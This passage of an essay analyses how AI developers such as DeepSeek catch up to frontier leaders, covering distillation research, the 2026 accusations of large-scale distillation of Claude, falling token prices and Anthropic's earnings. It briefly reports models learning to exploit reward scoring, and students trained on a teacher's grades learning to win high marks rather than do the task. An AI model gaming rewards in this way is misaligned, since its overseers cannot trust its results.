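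Suppose a leader has many promising ideas, each costs $5 million to test, and one in five works. The leader will need five tests on average, costing $25 million, to find one that works. A follower that knows which idea worked can test only that one, for $5 million. Real followers save less, because leaders keep the details secret. In Mansfield's research, imitators saved only about a third.

Followers can also read published research. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but a large public literature on step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning already existed. DeepSeek's researchers had contributed to it by publishing GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in early 2024, months before o1's release. DeepSeek was therefore well prepared to pursue the approach once o1 showed that it was worth the money.

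One experiment suggests that the method can produce a large improvement without copying OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that could not have learned from o1's answers because it came out a month before o1-preview. The new model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. This doesn't rule out that R1 itself benefited from OpenAI's outputs.

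DeepSeek still had failures. Its first attempts at reinforcement learning, on two smaller models, did not work. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, but the steps were hard to define and judge, and models learned to exploit the scoring. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring possible moves that helped Google DeepMind's AlphaGo master the board game Go, but a text can continue in far too many ways to search. DeepSeek published these failures, so the next follower could avoid some of them.

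This kind of saving shrinks as a follower approaches the frontier, because others have already solved fewer of the problems it faces.

### What investors and rivals concluded

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Many investors had taken $5.6 million to be the full cost of matching OpenAI, and feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips.

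AI shares soon recovered, as Cloutier and colleagues note, and the companies buying AI chips did not cut back. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet announced that it would invest about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before and largely for AI. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, and in October the first worth $5 trillion. These figures don't directly measure the value of OpenAI's lead, because Nvidia sells to leaders and followers alike, but they show that quick imitation had not persuaded the largest companies to slow down.

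Some people concluded that leads had become worthless, since anyone could soon have the same model for much less. The SemiAnalysis figures seem to support this. By the firm's count, open-weight models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. They took eight and a half months in the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after only 4.8 months.

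However, these lags are measured back to the *first* leading model of an era, and OpenAI was well ahead of K2.6 again within days. The analysts also still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests. Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue during the era in which followers caught up fastest, so a lead of a few months evidently had commercial value.

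Amodei argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, and again to ChinaTalk, that investors had misread R1. He said the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling by a factor of about four each year, so matching a six-month-old model would cost half as much as the original, and matching a year-old model a quarter as much. In his view, DeepSeek's improvements were real but about as large as this trend predicted, and what was new was that a Chinese company had made them.

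Amodei argues that cheaper training does not reduce spending, because companies use the savings to build stronger models. The number of chips a company can buy therefore still matters, and so do export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He did not expect the controls to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but thought they might stop it from getting a million, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide.

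He also wanted the controls to keep the race from getting worse. If the United States were two years ahead, it might be able to spend six months of that lead on making its models safe. If the two countries were level, he thought it would be rational for both to keep pushing forward. So he expected a short lead to make racing harder to stop, whereas Jervis's reasoning might suggest that it would calm the race.

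Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain from export controls, so Amodei's argument warrants some caution. But his prediction about spending has held up well.

Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for "economically valuable work", whereas Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's revenue grow. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 did have serious limits. DeepSeek itself said that R1 could not use search engines or other tools and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. By 2026, Fireworks, which hosts open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI had handled for outside developers at the end of March. On this reading, R1 matched o1 on tests long before open-weight models threatened the leaders' business.

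### Still a few months behind

V3.2 was DeepSeek's next large step. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it, and ordinarily the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2 uses sparse attention, in which a small component that needs little computation first selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens and the main mechanism processes only those. DeepSeek also spent more on later training, which cost over 10% as much as pre-training. For R1, later training had cost $294,000, about 5.5% of the cost of V3's pre-training.

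In DeepSeek's tests, V3.2 reasoned about as well as GPT-5, which had come out four months earlier. V3.2-Speciale, an experimental version that reasoned at greater length, scored 96% on the AIME 2025 math exam, while Google's two-week-old Gemini 3 Pro scored 95%. But Speciale used 23,000 tokens per problem to Gemini's 15,000, and it scored 31% to Gemini's 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects.

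Even so, DeepSeek wrote in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening. It blamed the amount of computation ordinary attention needs, too little spending on later training and open models' weak performance as agents. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that sparse attention is instead holding open-weight models back, because the gap reopened at about the time their developers adopted it. The timing is weak evidence because much else changed in the same months, and DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality when it switched to sparse attention.

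DeepSeek followed with V4 in 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 14.8 trillion for V3. Its pre-training took about three times as much computing as V3's, by a rough measure that multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company estimated that V4's reasoning trailed the best models by about three to six months. R1 had appeared four months after o1-preview, so DeepSeek was still about as far behind despite roughly tripling its pre-training computing.

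## How does distillation work, and how much catching up does it explain?

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Distilling a rival's model, as OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of doing, is controversial. If it is the main reason followers catch up so fast, then leads are short partly because leaders sell the outputs their rivals learn from; otherwise, leads would be short even without copying.

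A student model can learn from a teacher model's output probabilities, its written answers, or its grades of the student's own answers. Outsiders can usually get only written answers and grades from a closed model.

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the method its name. The paper starts from image classifiers, which assign a probability to every possible label. Ordinary training uses only the correct label, but the probabilities a trained classifier gives to the wrong labels also carry information. A classifier is very unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times likelier than mistaking it for a carrot. A student model that learns these small probabilities learns which things the teacher model treats as similar.

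The difficulty is that probabilities so close to zero hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flatten them with a number called the temperature, *T*. A classifier first computes a raw score *z* for each label and then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Normally *T* is 1. Suppose the teacher's scores for a picture of a BMW are 10, 4 and 0.

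| Label | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.4% |

The flattened probabilities are called soft targets. The student trains to match them and also, with a smaller weight *w*, to give the correct label:

loss = (1 − *w*) × *T*² × *H*(teacher at *T*, student at *T*) + *w* × *H*(correct label, student at 1)

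Here *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the student's probabilities *q* equal the target *p*. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the soft targets by a factor of *T*², so the formula multiplies the soft-target term by *T*² to compensate.

Suppose one student has exactly the teacher's scores and another has the scores for truck and carrot swapped. Both give BMW a probability of 99.75%, so their loss on the correct label is the same. At *T* = 5, however, the first student's cross-entropy with the teacher is 0.80 and the second's is 0.89. Training will therefore push the second student to rate a car as more similar to a truck than to a carrot, as the teacher does.

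Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one's soft targets, the probabilities it assigned to each digit, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probability of "3" that the large network assigned to images of other digits.

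In a language model, the labels are all the tokens it could write next. A company has the probabilities its own models assign to these tokens, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. Customers of a closed model generally see only the text.

### Learning from written answers

A follower with paid access can instead collect the teacher's answers to many questions, throw out those that are wrong or badly written, and train the student to predict the rest token by token, as if human experts had written them. Each example contains less information this way, because it includes only the tokens the teacher produced and not the probabilities it gave to the alternatives.

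Early results were disappointing. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before the imitation training, and more data of the same kind didn't help. They had learned to sound like ChatGPT, and one model's answer to a technical question had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

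Copying a narrow skill worked much better. A student model trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues also found that starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that open-weight developers should build better base models rather than rely on imitation.

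DeepSeek got better results two years later. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. One version learned from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had produced with R1. The other had no teacher and went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems.

| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
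| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, with much simpler training. It closed 78% of the gap between the other version and R1 on AIME, but only 43% on GPQA. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, was similarly uneven. It scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score, but 33.8% on GPQA, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Mathematical reasoning seems to pass from teacher to student more easily than scientific knowledge does.

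The two studies conflict less than they appear to. DeepSeek started from a much better base model. R1's answers included long worked solutions, whereas the ChatGPT conversations were a broad mix. DeepSeek also tested mostly on the same kinds of problems it trained on, so its approach is closer to the narrow copying that already worked in 2023.

DeepSeek's comparison also overstates how much a company close behind the leaders needs a teacher. Reinforcement learning works poorly on small models, but R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3's much larger base model without a teacher's worked solutions, did better on AIME than any of the distilled students. So a teacher matters most to developers of small models. A developer with a large model can save time and computing by copying, but it can also train without a teacher, at least on problems whose answers a computer can check.

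### Learning from the teacher's marks

A student model trained on a teacher's written answers sees only text that the teacher wrote. In use, though, it has to continue its own text, and after one mistake it may be in a position that none of the teacher's answers covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student make its own attempts and the teacher assess them. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) is an early study of the approach. With full access to the teacher, developers can compare the two models' probabilities at every token the student wrote and correct the student where it went wrong.

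A customer of a closed model can do a rougher version of this by asking it to grade each whole answer. In its account of an OpenAI letter to Congress, the Pakistani newspaper The News describes distillation this way, as an established model judging a newer one's answers.

Suppose the student writes four versions of an essay and the teacher gives them 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10. The formula that DeepSeek used for R1 subtracts the mean (6) from each score and divides by the standard deviation (1.41). The best essay therefore has an advantage of +1.41, the worst −1.41 and the other two zero, and training shifts the student towards the best one. Scores like these let the follower use reinforcement learning on writing, planning and other work that has no answer key. The risk is that a student trained for long enough learns to get high scores from the teacher instead of doing the task well, a problem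 DeepSeek ran into with its own model-based rewards.

In 2026, researchers were still debating how well on-policy methods work. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines where they help and where they hurt, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) deals with the failures. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) addresses the more basic question of whether the student learns from the teacher at all or mainly improves itself.

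### When a stronger teacher stops helping

The largest controlled study of distillation suggests that followers gain more as the leader's models improve, but only up to a point. In that study, *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities, and the researchers measured how well each student predicted ordinary text.

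Improving the teacher at first improved the student. Past a certain level of skill, a better teacher made the student worse, because the teacher's predictions became too hard for the student to imitate. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, which is affected by training as well as size. More capable students could make use of better teachers, so a follower needs a strong model of its own to get the full benefit of a frontier teacher. Gudibande and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their work with ChatGPT.

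Busbridge and colleagues also worked out when distillation saves computing. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, and running it takes 2. The full cost of distillation is then roughly

6 × *N*ₛ × *D*ₛ + 2 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₛ + 6 × *N*ₜ × *D*ₜ

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens, and s and t stand for student and teacher. The three terms are the cost of training the student, of running the teacher to produce its predictions, and of training the teacher in the first place.

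Suppose both models have 10 billion parameters, the student trains on 1 trillion tokens and the teacher trained on 5 trillion. Training the student then takes 6 × 10²² operations, running the teacher on the student's tokens takes 2 × 10²², and training the teacher takes 30 × 10²². A company that had to pay for all three would get a better student by spending the whole budget on ordinary training. A follower that uses a rival's model doesn't pay to train the teacher, except for whatever share of that cost the rival recovers through its prices. This is the free-riding that Lieberman and Montgomery describe in other industries.

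Even when the teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training only if the student had a modest amount of data or computing. With enough of either, ordinary training caught up, though that point came later for larger students. The study's models were tiny by frontier standards, and predicting text is not the same as reasoning, so I would not apply its thresholds to a company like Moonshot. Still, distillation probably helps developers most when they are short of computing.

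### The accusations of 2026

The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after R1 came out. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American companies.

Eleven days later Anthropic published a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

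| Developer | Exchanges | What they allegedly targeted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking answers against set criteria, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning as an agent, tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent and coordinating tools |

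According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used the marking as rewards for its reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says it watched MiniMax's campaign as it happened, and that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, a follower can start learning from a new frontier model almost at once, and most of the delay comes from training.

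In June Anthropic made a larger accusation, concerning Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, in a letter to US senators (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a summary of a Reuters story, reports that the accusation covered more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

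The letter also warned that distillation could help China match the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had then given only selected partners access to Mythos, so the accounts were presumably using its weaker public models.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, told Congress in April 2026 that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

DeepSeek had partly addressed the suspicion about OpenAI in its R1 paper. It wrote that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding any OpenAI-generated text in the last phase of pre-training. This is a plausible account of how some copying happens unintentionally. The paper predates Anthropic's accusation and does not address it.

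Alibaba had not responded when the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique when they met American officials in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific.

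That exchange comes from a Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't come from the American companies, whose account records outsiders can't check. The documents show that distillation of American models has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use.

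In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages, then used them to further train an Alibaba model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper from the same university and the delivery company Meituan describes training a smaller model to organise teams of AI agents, using plans for such teams produced by GPT-4o.

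The researchers were probably not trying to hide anything, since they published these papers. Most of the examples involve either small student models or teacher models that were no longer at the frontier. The papers show that the practice is common in China, but not that it produced China's best models.

### How much of the catching up comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes a weaker claim, that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed the official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

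The speed of catching up doesn't show how much of it is due to distillation, because rivals also catch up without copying. OpenAI matched the first version of Mythos Preview at hacking within weeks, and it is very unlikely to have done so by distillation, since only Anthropic's partners could use the model. Companies that read the same research, buy similar chips and work towards the same tests will often reach similar capabilities at about the same time.

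The number of exchanges doesn't match the companies' success very well either. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February accusation. Moonshot had about a quarter as many as MiniMax, yet it was Moonshot's Kimi K3 that narrowed the gap in July. Z.ai, which had the open-weight model that was best at hacking in October, is not among the four companies Anthropic named, though it may have distilled other models or escaped notice.

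But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a student model learns. DeepSeek's 150,000 would be nearly a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1, and the team at Shanghai Jiao Tong worked with far fewer. A few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a narrow skill. DeepSeek's small share makes it unlikely that Claude was the main source of its progress, but it doesn't rule out a useful contribution.

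A rough calculation suggests that distillation would help mainly in later training, when developers teach a model particular skills. If each exchange in the Alibaba case yielded 10,000 tokens, which is probably generous, the total would be 288 billion. DeepSeek trained V4 on 33 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many. So even the largest alleged campaign was too small to replace pre-training, in which a model gets most of its general knowledge, but it was very large compared with the material developers use in later training.

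Anthropic's list of targets is mostly agent work and coding, which are also the strengths of Moonshot's K3. One would expect roughly this overlap if Moonshot had learned those skills from Claude, but also if it had concentrated on what customers pay for, so the overlap is only suggestive evidence of distillation.

Distillation might also help explain why open models trail by less on public tests than on private ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned in a memo that distilled models could appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If a developer trains a model on a teacher's answers to thousands of questions resembling a public test, the model will improve more on that test than on unfamiliar work. But tuning a model to public tests without a teacher would have the same effect.

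Distillation has probably sped up Chinese progress in coding and agent work, and it is clearly important for small models. The public evidence doesn't establish that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed, and the companies and officials who favour that explanation also want tighter export controls. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. To get one, a developer would have to train two large models from the same base, one with a rival's outputs and one without. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model comes closest to this test, but the model is too small to show how much time distillation saves at the frontier.

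American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. They build products on Chinese open-weight models and can read the methods that DeepSeek publishes. DeepSeek also trained a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on R1's outputs and released it free for anyone to download. That version scored 70% on AIME 2024.

### Why copying doesn't put the follower ahead

Distillation trains a student model to match its teacher, so even a perfect match is only as good as the teacher. In practice, students usually fall a little short. All six students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored below R1 on all four tests in the table above. Hinton and colleagues found the same in speech recognition. Averaging the predictions of ten models raised accuracy from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single model distilled from that average reached 60.8%.

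Students sometimes overtake their teachers. In one experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, the teacher solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, and a student of the same size improved from 14.4% to above the teacher's score. Busbridge and colleagues also found that some students overtook their teachers, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies on-policy methods to such cases. A capable student can sometimes learn the general pattern in a teacher's answers without copying all of the teacher's mistakes.

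These exceptions help a follower less than they seem to. The teacher in the mathematics experiment got four out of five problems wrong, so its student had plenty of room to do better. To overtake a frontier teacher this way, a follower would probably need a student with at least as much underlying ability as the teacher, and a company that could build one would already be close to the frontier.

Developers more usually get past the teacher by adding something that didn't come from it. DeepSeek wrote that reinforcement learning after distillation could improve its students substantially, though it left this for others to try. It expected going much further might take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which need a lot of computing. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong similarly warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

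The teacher's developer keeps working while the follower catches up. Suppose a follower takes three months to collect a new model's outputs and train on them, and ends up 2 points below that model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises 3.5 points in that time, leaving the follower 5.5 points behind, or nearly five months. If it does the same with the next frontier model, it will be 5.5 points behind again. Faster training would shorten the lag but not eliminate it.

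A company that only distils can therefore keep the leader's advantage small without taking the lead. Rivals that do their own research are a bigger threat to the leader, including those that use distillation to save time on everything else. The leader could prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it to itself, as Anthropic did with Mythos for a while, but it would then give up most of the income from selling that model.

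## Do falling prices take away the leader's earnings?

Rivals that catch up reduce a leader's earnings when they force it to cut prices or take its customers. AI prices have fallen very fast since 2023, yet the leading companies' revenues have multiplied. Both can happen because prices fall most steeply for abilities that were new a year or two earlier, and by then the leaders are selling something better.

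### How fast prices fall

The constant-capability price is the lowest price of a fixed level of performance at a given date. Researchers measure it by picking a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date.

Customers pay one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). In a study of prices up to early 2025, Epoch AI averaged the two, weighting the input price three times as heavily as the output price. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output in March 2023, so its combined price was (3 × 30 + 60) / 4 = $37.50. GPT-4 scored about 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate science questions. The table tracks the cheapest model that scored at least as high.

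| Cheapest model at GPT-4's level | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

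The price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months. That is a 27-fold fall each year based on the first and last prices alone, but Epoch got a 40-fold fall by fitting a trend to the logarithms of all six prices. The level is also low, since the questions have four options and guessing would score 25%.

Higher levels of performance got cheaper just as quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56% in June 2024 and cost $6. DeepSeek-V3 matched that score in December for $0.48. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched it in February 2025 for $0.18, 97% less than Anthropic had charged eight months earlier.

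Epoch did the same for six benchmarks, at several performance levels on each. Prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. The fastest trends began after January 2024 and covered only about a year, so Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

Later research found that prices fell more slowly, partly because it measured cost differently. Reasoning models use so many tokens that an answer can be expensive even when each token is cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. It then estimated how quickly the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025, using only models that offered the best value when they were released.

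| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Customers pay most for coding, but the software estimate rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all. At the other two rates, the price of a given ability halves every three and a half to five months. If a follower takes four months to match a new model, the price of that model's abilities will have roughly halved by then.

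It may well drop further, because the price of high performance falls faster. On GPQA Diamond, the price of scores in the top range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

Prices fall much more slowly for a customer who always buys the same tier of model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that token prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. The models in each tier also keep improving, so these customers get better models while paying less.

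### What makes prices fall

Whether falling prices reduce the leader's profit depends on why they fall. If chips get cheaper, the leader's own costs fall too, and it can lower its prices without losing profit. But a price cut made just to keep customers from leaving reduces its profit.

Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models to separate technical progress from thinner margins as causes of falling prices. Competition among the companies that host an open-weight model should keep its price close to the cost of running it, so the fall in open-weight prices is a fair measure of technical progress. If prices across all models fall faster than open-weight prices, that suggests sellers are accepting thinner margins. To account for cheaper hardware, the researchers used an earlier estimate that computing costs drop by 30% a year.

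Their figures imply the following split, in which the first three rows multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

| Source of the annual fall | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better algorithms and models | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

So technical progress explains most of the fall in prices. The margin figures are the least certain because they come from dividing one rough estimate by another, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that margins may not have shrunk. Epoch AI also found no clear evidence that thinner margins had driven prices down.

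"Better algorithms and models" covers the part of the price drop that the other two causes don't explain. It includes distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and better training data. Much of it comes from making models smaller. In Epoch's data, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters beat GPT-3's score on a general knowledge test in September 2024. It cost 8 cents per million tokens, while GPT-3 had cost $60 in 2021, a 750-fold difference. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so size accounts for a factor of about 58, and other savings account for the remaining factor of 13.

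The venture capital firm a16z gave a similar explanation in November 2024. Developers had learned to train small models on far more text than they once thought worthwhile. The firm also thought competition between hosts of open-weight models had reduced margins throughout the industry.

DeepSeek had already started a price war in China in May 2024 with its V2 model. *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a 2024 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists V2 at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, less than a hundredth of the original GPT-4's prices. Within weeks, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices too. Alibaba reduced one model's price by 97%, and Baidu made two models free.

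American companies rarely cut the price of a closed model once it was on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. Prices fell because someone, often the same company, released a newer model that did the same work for less.

OpenAI broke with this habit in the summer of 2026. It had released GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, in the middle; and Luna, the smallest. Three weeks later, it cut two of the prices, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists these cuts and a temporary cut to Sol's price in August.

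| Version | Old price (input / output) | New price (input / output) | Fall in combined price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sol | $5 / $30 | $4 / $20 | 29% |
| Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 | 20% |
| Luna | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 | 80% |

OpenAI credited the July cuts to running its models more efficiently. Axios added that cheap Chinese open-weight models had pressured OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices. Both explanations are probably right. OpenAI made by far the deepest cut to Luna, the version most exposed to that competition. According to Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models already offered the best value at low and middle prices in November 2025, while closed models offered the best value at most high prices. Luna's price fell by 80%, so OpenAI has to sell five times as many Luna tokens to bring in the same revenue.

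### Why the newest models stay expensive

The price of the best available model has fallen much less than the price of any given level of ability. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor guide. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Astra. The blended price is $20 per million tokens, about half of what GPT-4 cost three and a half years earlier. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell by a factor of 300 in less than two years.

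Prices rose for a while in 2026. OpenAI's standard model cost $1.75 per million input tokens in the GPT-5.3 generation, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for GPT-5.5, so the price nearly tripled in a few months. It fell again when OpenAI cut Sol's price, and OpenAI now lists the standard version of GPT-6 at $2. Anthropic planned to raise the price of its mid-range Sonnet 5 by half on 1 September but cancelled the increase.

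Scarce computing capacity may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic told investors that capacity it rented at short notice cost significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. But a company with a better model can also charge more for it, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations using list prices.

The cost of using a model can also rise while its list price stays the same. Before a model reads a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, and the one Anthropic has used since Claude 4.7 produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. At $10 per million tokens, a document that used to count as a million tokens now costs $13 to process instead of $10.

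The larger effect is that customers now give models longer jobs. Suppose a programmer used to ask for short pieces of code, and each request used 5,000 tokens and cost 10 cents at $20 per million tokens. The price then halves, and the programmer starts handing whole tasks to an agent that uses 500,000 tokens per task. Each request then costs $5.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price per token generally fell. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the improvement among the best-value models was associated with higher spending per test. The share was much smaller for mathematics and software. OpenAI advertises Astra as needing fewer tokens and retries to finish a task, so bills may not keep rising at this rate.

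Larger bills mean more revenue for the seller, and customers accepted them for a time, but by June 2026 some were objecting. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand, but complaints about high bills were common enough that investors started asking whether customers would move to cheaper models.

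### What the leaders earn and owe

Anthropic published its accounts in October and November 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering. These accounts are the best evidence so far of what a company earns by being at the frontier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the latest figures.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
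| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion. It grew twelvefold while open-weight models were only a few months behind.

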